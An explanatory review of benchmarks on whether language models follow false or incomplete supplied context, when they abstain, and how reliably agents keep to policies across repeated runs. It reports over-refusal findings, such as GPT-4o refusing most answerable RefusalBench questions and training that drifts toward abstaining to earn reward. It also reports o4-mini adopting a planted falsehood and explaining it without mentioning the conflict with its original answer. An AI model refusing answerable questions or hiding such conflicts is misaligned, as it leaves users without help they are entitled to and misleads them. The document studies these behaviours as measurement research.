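Developers who worry that a document may be false often tell the model to check it before answering. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *FutureBench* and found that one such instruction made some models much easier to mislead.

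Lai and Huang used 3,629 questions about news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training data ended, and 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026. Each question comes with three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. The first supports the true answer, the second supports a planted false one, and the third doesn't contain the answer. Each model also answers every question without a passage, and a question is called *known* for a model if it answers correctly this way.

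The main comparison is between two prompts. *Baseline* tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if they conflict. *Verify* tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, to abstain if it isn't, and otherwise to base its answer mainly on the passage. *Verify* also lets the model use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

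In one example, the question is whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julian Castro. OpenAI's o4-mini answered "Becerra" under Baseline and "Castro" under Verify.

The table gives the results in percentages, with Baseline before the arrow and Verify after it.

| Model | False answers adopted, older events | False answers adopted, recent events | Correct with a true passage, older events | Correct with a true passage, recent events |
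|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 92.3 → 62.5 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 85.8 → 64.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 84.2 → 65.8 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 77.4 → 55.9 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.9 → 65.0 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6 → 60.9 | not tested | 71.6 → 56.0 |

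On older events, Verify made all five models adopt more false answers, and the increase was largest on questions they could answer on their own. GPT-5.1's adoption rate rose by 37 percentage points on known questions and by 14 on the rest. It switched to the planted answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly under Baseline.

Verify also made the models less accurate when the passage was true, mostly because they abstained. Abstentions account for 97.5% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this, because a model that rejects a passage can answer from what it has learned under Baseline but has to abstain under Verify. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly under Baseline with either passage, but under Verify it accepted the false passage and abstained on the true one.

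The results differed for questions about recent events. Without a passage, the models could answer only 1% to 10% of these questions, so they had few correct answers to lose. Most models adopted the planted answer around 90% of the time under Baseline. Verify changed this rate little for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it for Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. When these three stopped giving the planted answer, they mostly abstained instead of answering correctly. Claude abstained on 243 of 247 such questions. Only o4-mini adopted more false answers under Verify on recent events as well.

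Verify combines a request to check with a rule about which source takes priority. To separate the effects of the two, Lai and Huang tested more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. *Passage-first* gives the passage priority but doesn't ask for a check. In all five models tested, adoption was higher under Passage-first than under Baseline, and lower under Verify than under Passage-first. For o4-mini, the rates were 82.3% under Baseline, 97.3% under Passage-first and 95.6% under Verify. It therefore seems that the priority rule causes the harm and that checking reduces it a little.

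The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the prompts also differ in other wording and Lai and Huang didn't run Passage-first on the older events, where Verify had its largest effects.

A prompt with the opposite rule worked much better on older events. It warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and instructs the model to trust its own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost, and its accuracy on true passages stayed within one percentage point of Baseline. But the prompt's success depends on the model knowing the answer. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still adopted 75% of the false answers.

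A model that abandons a correct answer because a passage contradicts it may not warn the user. Lai and Huang took 31 questions about recent events on which o4-mini had done this. They asked it to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed, and then to answer. It gave the false answer again in 27 cases, and its explanations didn't mention its original answer or any conflict.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the responses, and no human checked the grades. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of its grades in a sample of 200. Errors in 8% of grades couldn't produce changes as large as those for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, though they could affect some of the smaller changes. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.1, was a year old when the paper came out, and the current leading models may respond differently.

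### Restating false facts

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, published two months earlier, Kochelka and colleagues at Charles University in Prague found almost no effect from false facts. Their models received up to nine database entries, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and had to express them all in a sentence or two rather than answer questions.

The researchers started from 1,023 sets of true entries about Czech and Slovak subjects. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places and dates, and fictional versions by inserting invented ones. Nine models with downloadable weights wrote up the entries in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, graded each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entries.

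On matched sets, texts based on counterfactual entries scored on average 0.049 points lower than texts based on true ones, and texts based on fictional entries scored 0.030 points lower. Small models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, so the language affected scores far more than whether the input was true.

A few texts can fail seriously even when the average is this close to zero. If one text in eighty fell from 5 to 1 and the others stayed the same, the average would drop by about 0.05. The researchers found cases in which a model overrode its input. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical date, 1620. An extra instruction to treat every entry as authoritative, however false it seemed, didn't help, and the overall average fell by 0.012.

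### How the grader changed the result

The estimate of 0.049 depends on using Kimi K3 as the grader. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same texts, the penalty for counterfactual entries was 0.177, more than three times as large. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could have reported a clear conflict between supplied facts and learned knowledge.

They preferred Kimi to DeepSeek because its grades agreed better with people's. On 108 texts they had not used to refine the grading instructions, Kimi's agreement with the human grades was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek's was 0.35, down from 0.56 on the texts they had used. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Kimi but was too expensive to grade more than 100,000 texts.

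Kimi also seems to score true statements too high relative to counterfactual ones. On the texts that people graded, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true entries but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times the penalty that Kochelka and colleagues were trying to measure. It can't simply be subtracted from the result for all texts, because they deliberately included many difficult texts in this sample. Still, the actual penalty could easily be zero.

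A grader, like the tested model, has to set aside its own knowledge and compare a text with a source, and it can fail in the same way. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example in which the supplied passage says that people can treat most toothaches at home, and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked the response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check whether the response matched the passage's answer. This kind of bias makes models look less faithful to false facts than they are.

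### Why learned knowledge interferes in some tasks

Sun and colleagues offer the best explanation of why the results vary so much. They first identified what each model had learned by checking that it gave the same answer to several wordings of a question. They then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, and used the same passages in different tasks. For example, one model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is Mars's gravity, and an absurd one is a dance party.

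Contradictions hardly affected how well models copied a sentence out of the passage. When models had to answer a question from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned.

The researchers also reversed the task and told models to ignore the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. So the model relied on the passage despite the instruction, after making the opposite mistake in the original task.

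Kochelka and colleagues probably found so little effect mainly because rewriting database entries is close to copying. Their prompt also makes clear which source to use, and it contains no question like "Whom did Biden pick?" that could trigger an answer the model learned in training.

Another reason could be that the entries were obscure. Even the best model correctly identified entries as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%, so many of the false entries contradicted nothing it had learned. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest models averaged 4.92 on entries they had labeled as false and 4.94 on those they had labeled as true.

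The results of Kochelka and colleagues are also closer to FutureBench's than they first appear. Their models usually repeated false statements when told to, and the models in FutureBench often did so even when told to give the answer they believed. When Lai and Huang told six models to ignore outside knowledge, the models gave the planted answer to between 88.5% and 95% of the questions about recent events, which is good adherence. FaithEval is the exception, and its falsehoods contradict things that every model has learned thoroughly, such as why wood floats.

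### Which answer should count as correct

These tests differ both in what they tell the model and in the response they want.

| Test | Instruction about the supplied text | Correct response when the text is false |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | None; the models learned the task from examples | The false answer |
| ClashEval (Wu and colleagues) | Use it to answer | The true answer |
| FaithEval (Ming and colleagues) | Use only this text | The false answer |
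| FutureBench (Lai and Huang) | Depends on the prompt | The true answer, whatever the prompt |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Use only these entries | The false statement |

The strongest reason to reward following a false statement is that a model often can't tell an error from an update. A law that changed after the model's training data ended looks just like a misprint. A model that corrects its documents whenever they disagree with its memory will sometimes undo updates that the developer meant the documents to provide. It may also override private rules, such as the clinic's rule against vaccinating children under five, which the clinic may have good reasons for even if doctors elsewhere do otherwise.

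However, the text may come from a source nobody has checked. Wu and colleagues mention that Google's AI summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages. Attackers can also plant text for a model to find, and in medicine a false document can hurt someone. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues test this problem in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* by having models judge treatments from counterfactual evidence presented as clinical trial results.

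Whether a model should follow a text that contradicts what it has learned depends on the use. It should follow the text when the task is to summarize or translate a document, report what a witness claimed, continue a story, or apply an organization's prices and policies. It should resist the text when the user wants the truth and the text is only evidence, as with web search or a question about a drug dose.

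The most helpful response would often point out that the document disagrees with what the model has learned. A chatbot could say that the document gives a dose of 300 mg, that this is far above the usual maximum, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist. FaithEval calls for the exact answer and FutureBench for the final answer only, so neither test can give credit for such a response.

Developers have to choose between factual accuracy and faithfulness to the context, because training a model for one can weaken the other. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, warn that methods for making models more factual can make them overconfident in their learned knowledge and less faithful to the context. Conversely, when He and colleagues trained a model to follow lists of facts, it became much more likely to repeat false ones.

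A score from any of these tests therefore means little until the tester specifies whether the model should follow the passage or what it has learned. GPT-5.1's 74.8% under Verify is an error rate if the model should give true answers. If the developer wants it to follow the passage, 74.8% is closer to an adherence score, and the 42.7% under Baseline would be the worse result.

The Verify prompt is especially hard to interpret because it makes the passage the main source but also lets the model use its own knowledge to detect contradictions. A model that detects one is supposed to abstain. On a strict reading, a model that answers "Becerra" from memory has disobeyed the prompt, although FutureBench counts that answer as correct.

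Testers who use the same benchmark may not apply the same standard. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes all of FaithEval and counts following a false premise as correct. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal work, uses the parts of FaithEval with missing and conflicting information but not the counterfactual part. A model that refused to say that wood is magnetic would lose points in *aiXamine* but not in *Thomson*.

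Whether the sheet or the model's learned knowledge should take priority can also vary within a single fact set. The clinic might want its sheet to override what the model has learned about opening hours, prices and the minimum age, but want the chatbot to refer the patient to a nurse if the sheet listed an impossible dose. The prompt would have to state both rules. To test them, the clinic would need true and false versions of each kind of fact, as well as the model's answers without the sheet.

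## Tests in which a needed fact is missing

Following a set of facts includes detecting when a needed fact is missing. If the clinic deletes fact 4 from its sheet and the chatbot still quotes $30 for a flu shot, the chatbot is no longer following the sheet, even if $30 is still the price.

Many benchmarks test abstention on one set of questions and correct answering on another. FaithEval's unanswerable questions, for example, are separate from its counterfactual ones. Suppose a tester asks the clinic's chatbot five questions about flu shots, which the sheet covers, and five about parking, which it doesn't. A chatbot that answers anything about flu shots and declines anything about parking gets a perfect score, even if it never checks whether the sheet covers the question. If a chatbot does badly on the parking questions, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the missing facts or the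 topic. Keeping the question the same and changing only the text avoids both problems.

### One question, two contexts

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* tests models with a needed fact removed in PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 items. Each item has a question, a known answer, and two nearly identical contexts, one sufficient to answer the question and one insufficient. In one item, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient context is a paragraph about private schooling that mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient context omits only the words "in Massachusetts in 1852".

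The questions come from existing datasets. For 1,000 *multi-hop* questions, which require facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one needed passage with an irrelevant one. For 762 questions that each rely on a single passage, a language model rewrote the passage without the key information, and two postgraduate students discarded rewrites that still supported an answer. The researchers treated another 791 questions the same way and used each twice, once with a true passage and once with a counterfactual one.

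The prompt instructs the model to use only the supplied context and to reply "I don't know" if it isn't enough. A grader then labels each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. If *y*⁺ is the response to the sufficient context, *y*⁻ is the response to the insufficient one, and *P* is the share of items, the main measures are:

- over-answering = *P*(*y*⁻ is correct or wrong)
- over-abstention = *P*(*y*⁺ is an abstention)
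- leakage = *P*(*y*⁻ is correct)
- decision accuracy = *P*(*y*⁺ is correct or wrong, and *y*⁻ is an abstention)
- strict accuracy = *P*(*y*⁺ is correct, and *y*⁻ is an abstention)

Leakage is meant to detect answers that come from learned knowledge. The model gets credit on the two accuracies only when it behaves properly with both contexts.

Suppose the clinic writes one question for each of its five facts. It asks each question twice, once with the full sheet and once with the relevant fact deleted.

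| Chatbot | Right with the full sheet | Right with the fact deleted | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, correctly when the fact is there | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Always abstains | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Checks the sheet, with one mistake of each kind | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 |

The first two chatbots each get half of the ten prompts right, but neither gets both prompts right in any pair. A tester who ran only the half that a chatbot gets right would call it perfect.

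The idea is older than PFaithBench. *MuSiQue* (2021), a multi-hop dataset, has a version that pairs each question with a sufficient and an insufficient context and gives no points unless the model correctly judges whether each context is sufficient. PFaithBench's comparison with earlier benchmarks lists MuSiQue as unpaired, which does not account for that version. FutureBench also reuses each question with a passage that lacks the answer, and *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes language puzzles unsolvable by deleting one example.

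### Most models answer too often

The researchers tested 27 models with downloadable weights. They ran 12 of these twice, with and without a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, which gave 39 sets of results. Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 (the paper's text gives 35). The table shows some of these results as percentages averaged over the four parts of the benchmark.

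| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 30.4 | 5.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 53.5 | 3.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
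| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

Reasoning raised over-answering in 10 of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B was worst on multi-hop questions, answering 80% of the time when a passage it needed was missing. Qwen3.5-2B hardly changed. Qwen3.5-9B over-answered less with reasoning and had the highest strict accuracy of all 39. The paper doesn't explain this exception, and size alone can't account for it, because both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter versions got worse.

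Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a different method in *AbstentionBench*. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, using 20 datasets that include questions a model shouldn't answer definitively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. When the researchers deleted the background from math and science problems, the models often made up what was missing. Their written reasoning frequently included doubts that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

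The most likely cause is that developers train these models by rewarding answers that a computer can check as correct. "I don't know" gets no reward, so a guess never earns less than abstaining and sometimes earns more. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that abstention got worse at the stage that used such rewards.

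*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* also links over-answering to leakage, but leakage accounts for less than half of it. The Llama models over-answered 36.4% of the time on average and leaked the reference answer 14.7% of the time. For the Qwen3.5 models, reasoning raised over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6% while leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9%, so most of the extra answers were wrong.

The leakage formula can miss leakage, though, as one of the paper's examples shows. A sentence in a counterfactual passage gives Catalan as the native language of the singer Camila Cabello. With that sentence removed, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Spanish", reasoning from Cabello's birth in Cuba. The paper presents this as a typical case of leakage, but the formula counts it as a wrong answer because the reference answer is Catalan. The formula also counts a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question as leakage.

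Some of the recorded over-answering may also be legitimate, because replacing a passage in a multi-hop question may leave enough information to work out the answer. These questions come from two datasets that *MuSiQue* found easier to answer by shortcuts than its own, for instance by using one passage instead of two. The researchers kept all 1,000 of these items but discarded more than a fifth of the rewritten ones.

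Pairing matters more for building the test than for scoring it. For every model in the table, multiplying the rate of correct answers with the fact by the rate of abstention without it, in each part of the benchmark, gives a result within about one percentage point of the strict accuracy. Knowing that a model can answer a question therefore barely helps predict whether it will abstain on the same question when the fact is missing.

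### Training moves errors from one kind to the other

The researchers then trained several small models on paired examples. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When the context lacked the fact, abstaining earned +1 and any answer earned −1. When the context contained the fact, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention −1.

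They varied the share of training examples with sufficient context. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, again averaged over the four parts.

| Share of answerable examples | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| 0% | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| 75% | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
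| 100% | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Training on more answerable examples generally led to more over-answering, and training on more unanswerable ones led to more over-abstention. An even mix worked best, and scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following stayed about the same. After training on this mix, the model gave far fewer unsupported answers than before, but it also refused more questions that it could have answered.

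The rewards matter as well as the mix of examples. In another experiment, a wrong answer and an abstention were penalised equally when the needed fact was present. With these rewards and 25% answerable examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached a strict accuracy of 1.4% on the questions with true passages from the counterfactual dataset, compared with 67.0% under the original rewards. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) plausibly attributes this to abstaining being an easy way to earn a reward. An answer earns one only if the model both attempts the question and gets it right, so training drifts towards abstention. The paper's remedy is to add irrelevant passages to answerable questions, so that the model learns to answer despite them.

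In one experiment, the training data did not pair answerable and unanswerable examples. All the answerable ones came from the multi-hop data and all the unanswerable ones from the single-passage data. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on this data, answered 63% of multi-hop questions when a needed passage was missing and abstained on 62% of single-passage questions when the answer was there. When it was trained with the sources swapped, it abstained on 96% of answerable multi-hop questions and answered 83% of unanswerable single-passage ones. The model had apparently learned to use the dataset a question came from as the cue for whether to answer.

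A test with the same mismatch would not have revealed this. The first of these two models answered 82% of answerable multi-hop questions correctly and abstained on 99% of unanswerable single-passage questions, so it would have scored very well on such a test. But its strict accuracy on the two kinds of question was 27% and 32%.

### Deciding whether a context is sufficient

PFaithBench's researchers know which contexts are insufficient because they made them that way. When the documents come from a search system, a person or model has to judge whether they are sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, and the person or model doing the labeling doesn't need to know the right one.

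The definition allows inference from the text but not guesswork. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text says only that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

People labeled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text matched 81%.

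On these 115 pairs, when the context was sufficient, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer 13% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 14% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3%. Better retrieval alone would not fix these errors. When the context was insufficient, the rates were 15%, 40% and 37%, so missing facts made a large difference for Gemini and Claude but little for GPT-4o. But only 52 of the pairs had insufficient contexts, so a single response changes each of these rates by about two percentage points.

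Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's labels on larger benchmarks and found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. The paper suggests that the models mostly already knew the answer. Some of the questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the text supplied part of the needed information and the model knew the rest.

Labeling errors probably contributed too. Gemini labeled the context as insufficient for 55% of the questions from MuSiQue's answerable set, even though that set includes the supporting paragraphs for every question. Some of these paragraphs may leave gaps, but the label is hard to trust for questions of this kind.

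Because so many of the answers given with insufficient context were right, Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining in every such case. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the proportion of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning worked less well. After they trained a small Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers, its abstention rate on MuSiQue questions fell from 12% to 2%. This fits the PFaithBench results, in which training on mostly answerable questions made models more likely to answer.

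### Should the model use general knowledge instead?

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot whether to skip breakfast before a flu shot. The fact sheet given to the chatbot doesn't mention breakfast, but the model learned in training that there is no need to skip it, and most patients would rather hear that than "I don't know". Joren and colleagues count a correct answer from learned knowledge as a success, while PFaithBench counts it as an error.

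Refusing too often makes a model less useful. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages to introduce flaws such as ambiguity or missing information. Some flaws were serious, and others should not stop a competent model from answering. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for refusal, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was good at abstaining but also had the highest over-abstention rate, 26%.

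Whether a true answer from outside the supplied text counts as a success depends on the instruction, as it does when the supplied facts are false. If the instruction limits the model to the supplied text, such an answer violates it. By that standard, many of the answers that Joren and colleagues counted as successes are failures, because their prompt asked for answers "using only the provided search results".

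Unless the prompt clearly tells a model to use only the given material, a test mostly measures the model's default behavior. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a small pilot with three-part questions whose reference material often covered only one or two parts. When the prompt supplied the material without restricting the model to it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material, and to say where it fell short, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The Llama model also began to withhold 7% of the answers that the material contained.

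PFaithBench's prompt contains much the same instruction, yet Llama 3.1 8B over-answered 49% of the time there. The results probably differ because Mohammadi left out whole topics, while PFaithBench removes a few words from a passage that otherwise looks as if it should answer the question.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, supports this reading. The prompt told three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to abstain if the context was insufficient. When passages on related subjects replaced all the relevant ones, the models answered at most 1% of the time. With good passages, the instruction also reduced the share of questions they answered from 92% to 79%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

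A model can also give a response that falls between answering and abstaining. The chatbot could reply that the clinic's information doesn't cover breakfast, that people generally don't need to fast before a flu shot, and that the patient can call to check. PFaithBench has no way to give credit for this reply, because it accepts only an answer or "I don't know". Mohammadi's part-by-part scoring can give credit for answering what the material covers and withholding the rest, but it would still count the general advice as an unsupported claim.

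It also catches an error that a check for abstention alone would miss. Even when told to stay within the material, the models sometimes overstated it. Asked whether job sites allow automated applications, one model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "No".

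## Tests over repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations

Most benchmarks put each question to a model once. A clinic's chatbot gets the same question hundreds of times, in different words and at different points in a conversation, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence that the next patient will get a correct answer. To measure reliability, testers have to repeat each case and decide how to summarize the results.

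### Summarizing repeated answers

The *mean rate* is the share of all attempts that succeed. It is the same, 90%, for both chatbots described earlier, even though the first always fails on the same tenth of the clinic's questions and the second fails one time in ten on each question.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that distinguishes the two chatbots. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The first chatbot always succeeds on nine questions in ten and always fails on the other, so its pass^8 is 0.90. The second has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any question, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

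The similar-looking *pass@k* is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts automatically and keep one that works. It is less useful for a patient, who gets one answer and can't tell whether it was a good attempt.

*Agreement across runs* is the chance that two attempts at the same question give the same result. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compute it as the average similarity over all pairs of responses. If nine of ten responses quote $30 and one quotes $35, then 36 of the 45 pairs match and agreement is 0.80. For free text, a model can judge whether two responses mean the same thing, but the judge's mistakes then look like inconsistency. Raj and colleagues also offer a significance test for perfect agreement. This seems unnecessary when the comparison is reliable,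 because a single real disagreement rules out perfect agreement.

The *worst case over rewordings* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording tried. Adding wordings can lower this share but never raise it, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings.

| Measure | Same tenth of questions always fails | Every question fails one time in ten |
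|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement between two runs | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| pass^2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| pass^20 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Agreement doesn't measure whether the answers are right, while pass^k depends on both consistency and accuracy. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the mean success rate to isolate consistency. With eight attempts, this ratio is 1 for the first chatbot and 0.48 for the second.

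### How many runs a test needs

Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task, and preferably more. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If nine of ten runs succeed, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.20. This is too low for a task with a true success rate of 90%, but such a task will sometimes succeed in all ten runs and score 1, and over many tasks the estimates average out to the correct 0.43. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power would give 0.55 on average with ten runs per task, which is too high.

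Suppose the clinic asks its chatbot the price of a flu shot 30 times and gets the right answer every time. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300. The approximation is poor for very small tests. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

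The trials also have to be independent and cover the questions the result is meant to apply to. Running the price question 300 times doesn't measure how often the model gets the opening hours wrong. Asking 300 different questions once each puts a bound on the average failure rate, if they are a random sample of what patients ask. Asking 60 questions five times each falls between these two cases. If the model either always or never fails on a given question, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 3/60, or 5%. Any such bound applies only to the version the clinic tested, since companies change the models behind their chatbots.

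### Keeping to a policy while serving a customer

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells customer service software. It tests *agents*, models that can act through software tools, for example by cancelling an order. The agent's fact set consists of a written policy it receives and customer records it can look up in a database. The benchmark has 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

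GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one test, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The policy and the instruction together allow only one correct outcome. Software compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case the two amounts. This doesn't require a model to grade the agent, but it misses some policy violations. For example, an agent can pass even if it processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

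GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested, with a mean success rate of 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The agent ran at the setting that minimizes randomness but the simulated customer did not, so much of the variation between runs probably came from the customer's wording.

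A success on τ-bench doesn't always mean that the agent followed the policy. Without the policy in the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of its successes there needed only the tools and common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, whose rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline tasks are therefore the better test of whether an agent follows the policy.

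Some current models do far better on tests of this kind. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, GLM-5.2 averaged 98.2% on tasks from a telephone company, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 50.0%. With a mean of 98.2%, GLM-5.2 must be fairly consistent on these tasks, because its pass^8 can't be lower than 0.982⁸, or about 0.86. On the shop tasks it averaged 81.6%, so its pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.82. The reported spread of 1.8 points doesn't narrow that range much, because a benchmark average can stay steady while different tasks fail each time.

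### Consistency and robustness in agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency covers repeated success, as well as whether repeated runs take similar steps and cost about the same. Safety is how rarely an agent violates constraints, such as having to check a customer's identity, and how little harm the violations do.

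The main consistency score, *outcome consistency*, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is again the share of a task's runs that succeed.

Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to rewording is 0.90. The researchers tried five paraphrases of each instruction, changes to the format of data and tools, and simulated faults in the tools.

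They ran each task five times, which limits the precision of the consistency score. A task that truly succeeds half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because the observed share of successes is rarely close to one half. An earlier version of the formula was worse because it gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The current formula gives 0.36 to a task with four successes in five runs.

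Reliability improved less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare but serious failures. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files.

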